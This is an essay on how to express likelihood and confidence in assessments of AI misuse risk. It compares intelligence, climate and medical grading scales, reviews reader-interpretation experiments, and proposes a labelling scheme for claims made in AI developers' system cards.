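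Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that assigned odds to five phrases, from "almost certainly not" (about 7 percent) to "almost certain" (about 93 percent). They had started with eleven phrases but decided the evidence could rarely support such fine distinctions. Kent kept "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted writers to stop adding words like "serious" or "distinct" to it. Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", thought readers would take away only a general impression.

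"Could" is ambiguous. Kent notes in his footnotes that analysts also used it to describe a capability, as in "the Soviets could develop" a certain radar, even with no evidence that they were doing so. The same ambiguity occurs in writing about AI, where "this model could help a novice" may be a description of what happened in a test or a guess about what will happen in the world.

Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. Wark counted a phrase as having an agreed meaning if at least 70 percent of people gave odds within ten points of the most common answer. "Probably" passed easily, with 90 percent of analysts placing it close to 75 percent. "Could", "might" and "possibly" failed, as did "serious possibility", on which only 49 percent of analysts agreed. "May" passed, with most answers near 50 percent. But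 if someone marked a range, Wark recorded its midpoint, so an analyst who thought "may" covered everything from 10 to 90 percent counted as answering 50. Some of the apparent agreement on "may" therefore probably came from people who thought it didn't indicate any particular odds.

More recent experiments suggest that writers use words such as "could" and "may" for extreme outcomes. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) describes a study in which people learned that a set of batteries had lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. Asked how long such a battery "can" last, they chose 3.5 hours, although as few as 5 to 10 percent had lasted that long. People use "could", "may" and "possible" in much the same way. So someone who writes that AI "could" cause a million deaths may have the worst case in mind, while a reader takes it to mean roughly even odds.

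"Credible risk" is no better, because "credible" describes a source or an argument, and "risk" may refer to how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, or both. Teigen cites a proposed medical scale that calls any risk above 1 percent "high", but students and doctors took "high risk" to mean about 40 to 50 percent.

### Agreed words for likelihood

Directive 203, the US intelligence agencies' analytic standard, requires analysts to choose their likelihood terms from one of two sets, each covering the same seven probability bands. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives a similar "probability yardstick". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, has its own scale. The table gives one of the two US sets.

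| US Directive 203 | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance (1–5%) | Remote chance (up to 5%) | Exceptionally unlikely (under 1%) |
| Very unlikely (5–20%) | Highly unlikely (10–20%) | Very unlikely (under 10%) |
| Unlikely (20–45%) | Unlikely (25–35%) | Unlikely (under 33%) |
| Roughly even chance (45–55%) | Realistic possibility (40% to under 50%) | About as likely as not (33–66%) |
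| Likely (55–80%) | Likely or probable (55–75%) | Likely (over 66%) |
| Very likely (80–95%) | Highly likely (80–90%) | Very likely (over 90%) |
| Almost certain (95–99%) | Almost certain (95% to under 100%) | Virtually certain (over 99%) |

An event with a 40 percent chance is "unlikely" in a US intelligence assessment, a "realistic possibility" in a British one and "about as likely as not" in an IPCC report. An AI company that uses any of these terms therefore has to say which scale it is using, or give the number.

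For catastrophic misuse, a numerical probability is better than a verbal label. The median expert in one survey put the chance of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3 percent, which is below the lowest band on the American scale. The IPCC has a term for probabilities under 1 percent, but it covers both 0.3 percent and one in a million, a 3,000-fold difference.

The UK government prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data and a figure such as 55 percent would look too precise. A range in brackets partly addresses this concern. A Canadian intelligence unit put numbers beside its words from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff resisted at first because they worried that readers would think somebody had calculated the figures, but they got used to the practice and paid more attention to their estimates.

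Analysts may also ignore an official scale. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework. The analyst proposes four bands instead of seven, which would be easier to remember. But research suggests that forecasters of similar events can usefully distinguish nine to twelve levels of probability, and fewer bands would not help analysts express risks below 1 percent.

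### The dispute over confidence

Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how good the evidence and reasoning behind a likelihood judgment are. Lohn's two experts both put the likelihood at 25 percent, but their confidence differed because one had much more evidence than the other.

The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers can confuse the two. For example, a hurried reader of "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember "high" and "attack" and conclude that an attack is likely.

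Separating confidence from likelihood has not settled what confidence means. In 2019 the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, produced a critical paper on the subject, which ODNI released in 2024. The 2007 directive that first required agencies to state confidence levels did not define them. Most agencies adopted high, moderate and low but disagreed about the criteria. All of them emphasised the quality of sources. Some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Years of revised guidance did not end the confusion, and most reports appeared to default to "moderate".

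The paper considers whether the agencies should keep confidence levels and write better guidance, rebuild the reasoning behind the levels, replace them, or do nothing. It suggests that better guidance would probably not be enough, because the concept itself may be at fault.

They call it nonsensical to write that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and then add that confidence is low, since weak evidence can't justify near-certainty. The case is less clear when the probability is very low. An analyst might reasonably give a mass-casualty attack a very low probability because such attacks have been rare, but have low confidence in that estimate because the technology is changing quickly. A single scale for probability and confidence would hide this combination, which is common in AI risk.

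British analysts partly address this by rating their confidence on three criteria: the information they had, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what could reduce it. This explanation is more useful than the rating, since "moderate confidence" alone gives readers almost nothing to act on. Adding "because the only test used last year's model" shows them what to check.

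### What other schemes grade

| Scheme | What it grades | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| Admiralty code | One report and its source | A to F for the source, 1 to 6 for the information |
| IPCC confidence scale | A scientific finding | Very low to very high |
| GRADE | All the evidence on one medical outcome | High, moderate, low or very low |

In the Admiralty code, which NATO countries use, graders judge the source and the information separately, so an implausible story can get a poor mark even if it comes from a trusted source. They use F for a source they cannot judge and 6 for information they cannot judge. An anonymous boast on a criminal forum that a chatbot wrote working malware would probably get F6. Kent disliked that "possibly true" sits at 3, halfway down the scale, where it looks like a statement of odds. The code is useful for individual incident reports but does not grade a conclusion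 drawn from many of them.

According to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, the panel's confidence scale reflects both the amount of evidence and how far experts agree. Agreement is a doubtful guide to AI misuse because experts often rely on the same few sources. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three IPCC reports, notes criticism that report authors applied the IPCC's scales inconsistently and that the distinctions between the scales remain unclear. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* argues that "high confidence" at the end of a general statement can mean little more than "we think that".

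GRADE, which many panels use when writing medical guidelines, has clearer rules. Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high grade, and evidence from observational studies usually starts with a low one. Reviewers lower the grade if the studies are biased, inconsistent or imprecise, if researchers probably left unfavourable results unpublished, or if the evidence is indirect because it concerns people, treatments or outcomes other than those the guideline covers. They can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect.

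Under GRADE, the Active Site trial, in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI, would start at high as evidence about attackers using today's models. It would lose one grade for imprecision, because only nine people finished the core tasks, and at least one more for indirectness, because the participants were volunteers using models from 2025. It would end at low or very low, although it is the best trial of its type. Most threat assessments are untested arguments, for which GRADE has no starting grade.

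### What readers make of the labels

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports the most relevant experiment. In it, 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, read eight statements from US intelligence reports. Each statement contained one of four terms from the directive, such as "very unlikely". One group saw only the words. The others could open a table of official ranges, hover over the term to see its range, or read the range in brackets beside it.

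Participants gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the writer meant, and were scored on how much their range overlapped with the official one. Someone who read "very unlikely" as 1 to 15 percent, when the official range is 5 to 20, scored 53 percent, because the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together. The average score was 32 percent with words alone, 39 percent with the table, 40 percent with the hover feature and 66 percent with brackets. Just under half the people offered the table opened it.

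Wintle and colleagues also compare their results with those of David Budescu's team, which tested sentences from IPCC reports. The table shows how often people's best guesses fell inside the official range.

| What readers saw | US intelligence terms | IPCC terms |
|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 59% | 21% |
| Words and access to a table | 64% | 19% |
| Words with the range in brackets | 82% | 30% |

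Brackets helped in both cases, but most readers still misunderstood the IPCC terms. This may be partly because the IPCC's ranges overlap, so anything "very unlikely" is also "unlikely". EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Union's food safety agency, reports that some readers put the IPCC terms in the wrong order.

Specialists also disagree about what "likely" means. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* found that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took it to mean 50 percent or less. One took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. When an event is rare, even a 10 percent chance can seem high. Analysts of terrorism or pandemics also work with rare events and may use "likely" in the same way without noticing.

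### How developers mark their judgments

*ChatGPT agent*, a system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model) that OpenAI released in July 2025, is a good example of clear labelling. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" of the danger and called its decision to add safeguards precautionary, so readers can distinguish the decision from the evidence. They still can't tell how likely OpenAI thought the danger was, because the statement would be true whether its estimate was 2 percent or 60 percent.

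OpenAI's later wording on cyberattacks is harder to interpret. In 2026 OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The system card for GPT-6 Astra then called it the company's first model "to reach the Critical level" (OpenAI, 2026). A company that uses the same category both when it cannot rule out a capability and when it has found one should state each time which it means.

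Anthropic states some of its doubts in its recent cards. In June 2026 the company judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents. Greater uncertainty can justify raising a very low estimate, but a separate confidence rating would have let readers see how much of the change came from new evidence of danger and how much from doubt about the old estimate.

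Labelling a judgment as unvalidated does not make it well supported. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of a later card, urges Anthropic to develop new tests of model assistance with novel weapons, run larger trials with people and commission independent risk assessments.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* contains a poor example. It says the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment "makes clear" that some sophisticated actors wish to use AI models to do harm. Its support for this is that several states "likely" maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. On the directive's scale, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, and a state can have a weapons programme without wanting to use a particular company's model. The post then quotes the assessment's warning that advances in biotechnology "could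 lead to novel biological threats", and adds Anthropic's own claim that AI models "could" accelerate the weapons programmes. A reader in a hurry may credit both claims to the agencies, and neither comes with a likelihood.

When the British government announced its AI Biosecurity Lab, it said that AI "could lower barriers to harmful activity". That statement has the same weakness. Neither text is a formal intelligence assessment, and the precautions they support may be wise. But policymakers read such texts, and the wording obscures how much of the case is argument rather than evidence.

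### A short label

The following label combines the schemes above and adds details about the AI system that none of them needed. No organisation uses it in this form.

| Field | What the author writes | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Type of evidence | Argument, expert judgment, benchmark, red team, uplift trial, whole-chain test or observed misuse | GRADE, with argument added |
| Likelihood | A word with a percentage range beside it, applied to one precise statement | Directive 203 and the bracket experiments |
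| Confidence | High, moderate or low, in its own sentence, with the main reason | UK confidence ratings |
| Linchpin assumptions | Whatever would overturn the conclusion if it were false | Directive 203 |
| Model and date | The version tested, its tools and safeguards, and when | Reporting standards for AI tests |
| Reviewers and interests | Who checked the work, who paid, and whether anyone disagreed | Directive 203's rules on sources |
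| What would change the judgment | Specific results or events | Directive 203 and its British equivalent |

To label the claim "There is a credible risk that advanced AI could help novices make dangerous pathogens," the author first has to choose a statement that can be given a likelihood. One candidate is the rewritten claim that at least 25 percent of novices with a current AI agent and a biological design tool would finish the harmless laboratory exercise. The trial in the label below is real, but the likelihood and the reviewers are made up for illustration.

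| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of evidence | Argument, plus one related trial. Nobody has tested this combination of tools on novices. |
| Likelihood | There is a 5–20 percent chance ("very unlikely") that the statement is true. |
| Confidence | Low. The trial used older models and no design tool, and only nine people completed its core tasks. |
| Linchpin assumptions | Handling samples is still hard for beginners. Better advice from newer models does not remove most of that difficulty. |
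| Model and date | Leading models of summer 2025, with safety classifiers off. The author made this judgment in December 2026. |
| Reviewers and interests | Two biologists, paid by the author's institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. One preferred 20–45 percent. An industry body helped fund the trial. |
| What would change the judgment | A trial with current models, or evidence that novices can use automated laboratory equipment. |

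The label does not give the probability that someone will attack, which would need a separate entry with its own evidence about how many people would try. If the author has no basis for an estimate, they can honestly write "possible, but we cannot give odds", which is how Kent recommended using the word "possible".

Some untested claims deserve more than low confidence. For example, it's clear without a trial that a model with no access to a network can't attack it. But low confidence is a sensible starting point for most claims about combined misuse, and an author who chooses "moderate" should be able to name the evidence that justifies it.

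### Would labels survive in practice?

Labels often disappear when people summarise a document, as the words "we judge" did from the public paper on Iraq. Kent's office worried enough about this to overprint some tables in red, with an instruction never to use them without the accompanying warnings. Even authors can get a label wrong when they summarise their own work. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected a system card whose executive summary had described alignment risk as "low" when the body said "very low".

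The bracket experiment suggests a partial remedy in which the most important parts of the label go in the sentence that people will quote. A label such as "An untested analysis gives a 5 to 20 percent chance that..." is harder to remove than a footnote, because removing it means rewriting the sentence. The full table can go underneath. A journalist can still leave out the number, but the omission will be easy to spot.

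A more serious worry is that officials will see "untested" or "low confidence" and ignore a real threat. Wording does affect decisions. In an experiment Teigen describes, people read about a woman considering a new migraine treatment. Nearly all recommended it when told there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when told this was "quite uncertain", although people take both phrases to mean a probability of about 30 to 35 percent. Among those given only a number, 58 percent recommended it.

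"Could enable" and "no definitive evidence" probably have the same effect on officials, pushing them in opposite directions whatever the odds. Kent similarly noted that "improbable" sounds dismissive when the chance of something important is 30 percent. The worked label therefore gives the chance that the statement is true first and "very unlikely" second. The author can also state how much harm is at stake. Some officials will still use a low rating as an excuse to do nothing, but hiding it would deprive officials of information they need to choose between a cheap, temporary measure and an expensive, permanent one. None of these experiments gave a labelled AI threat assessment to officials with a real decision to make, so the size of the effect is unknown.

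Labels can also become boilerplate, as the American default to "moderate" suggests. Seven fields take time to complete, and a tired author will copy them from the last report. Editors could check whether the reason given for the confidence rating would fit a different assessment equally well. "Based on a range of sources" would fit nearly any assessment, while "only nine people completed the core tasks" is specific to one trial. Short notes could include only the type of evidence, the likelihood and the date.

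An organisation can also check its labels in bulk. If 90 percent of its assessments have moderate confidence, the rating barely distinguishes one from another. If the organisation records a percentage range each time, it can later count how often the statements it called 5 to 20 percent likely turned out to be true. That count will take too long to be useful for rare catastrophes, but for trial results and ordinary cybercrime, the organisation could learn within a few years whether its probability terms match the percentages on its scale.
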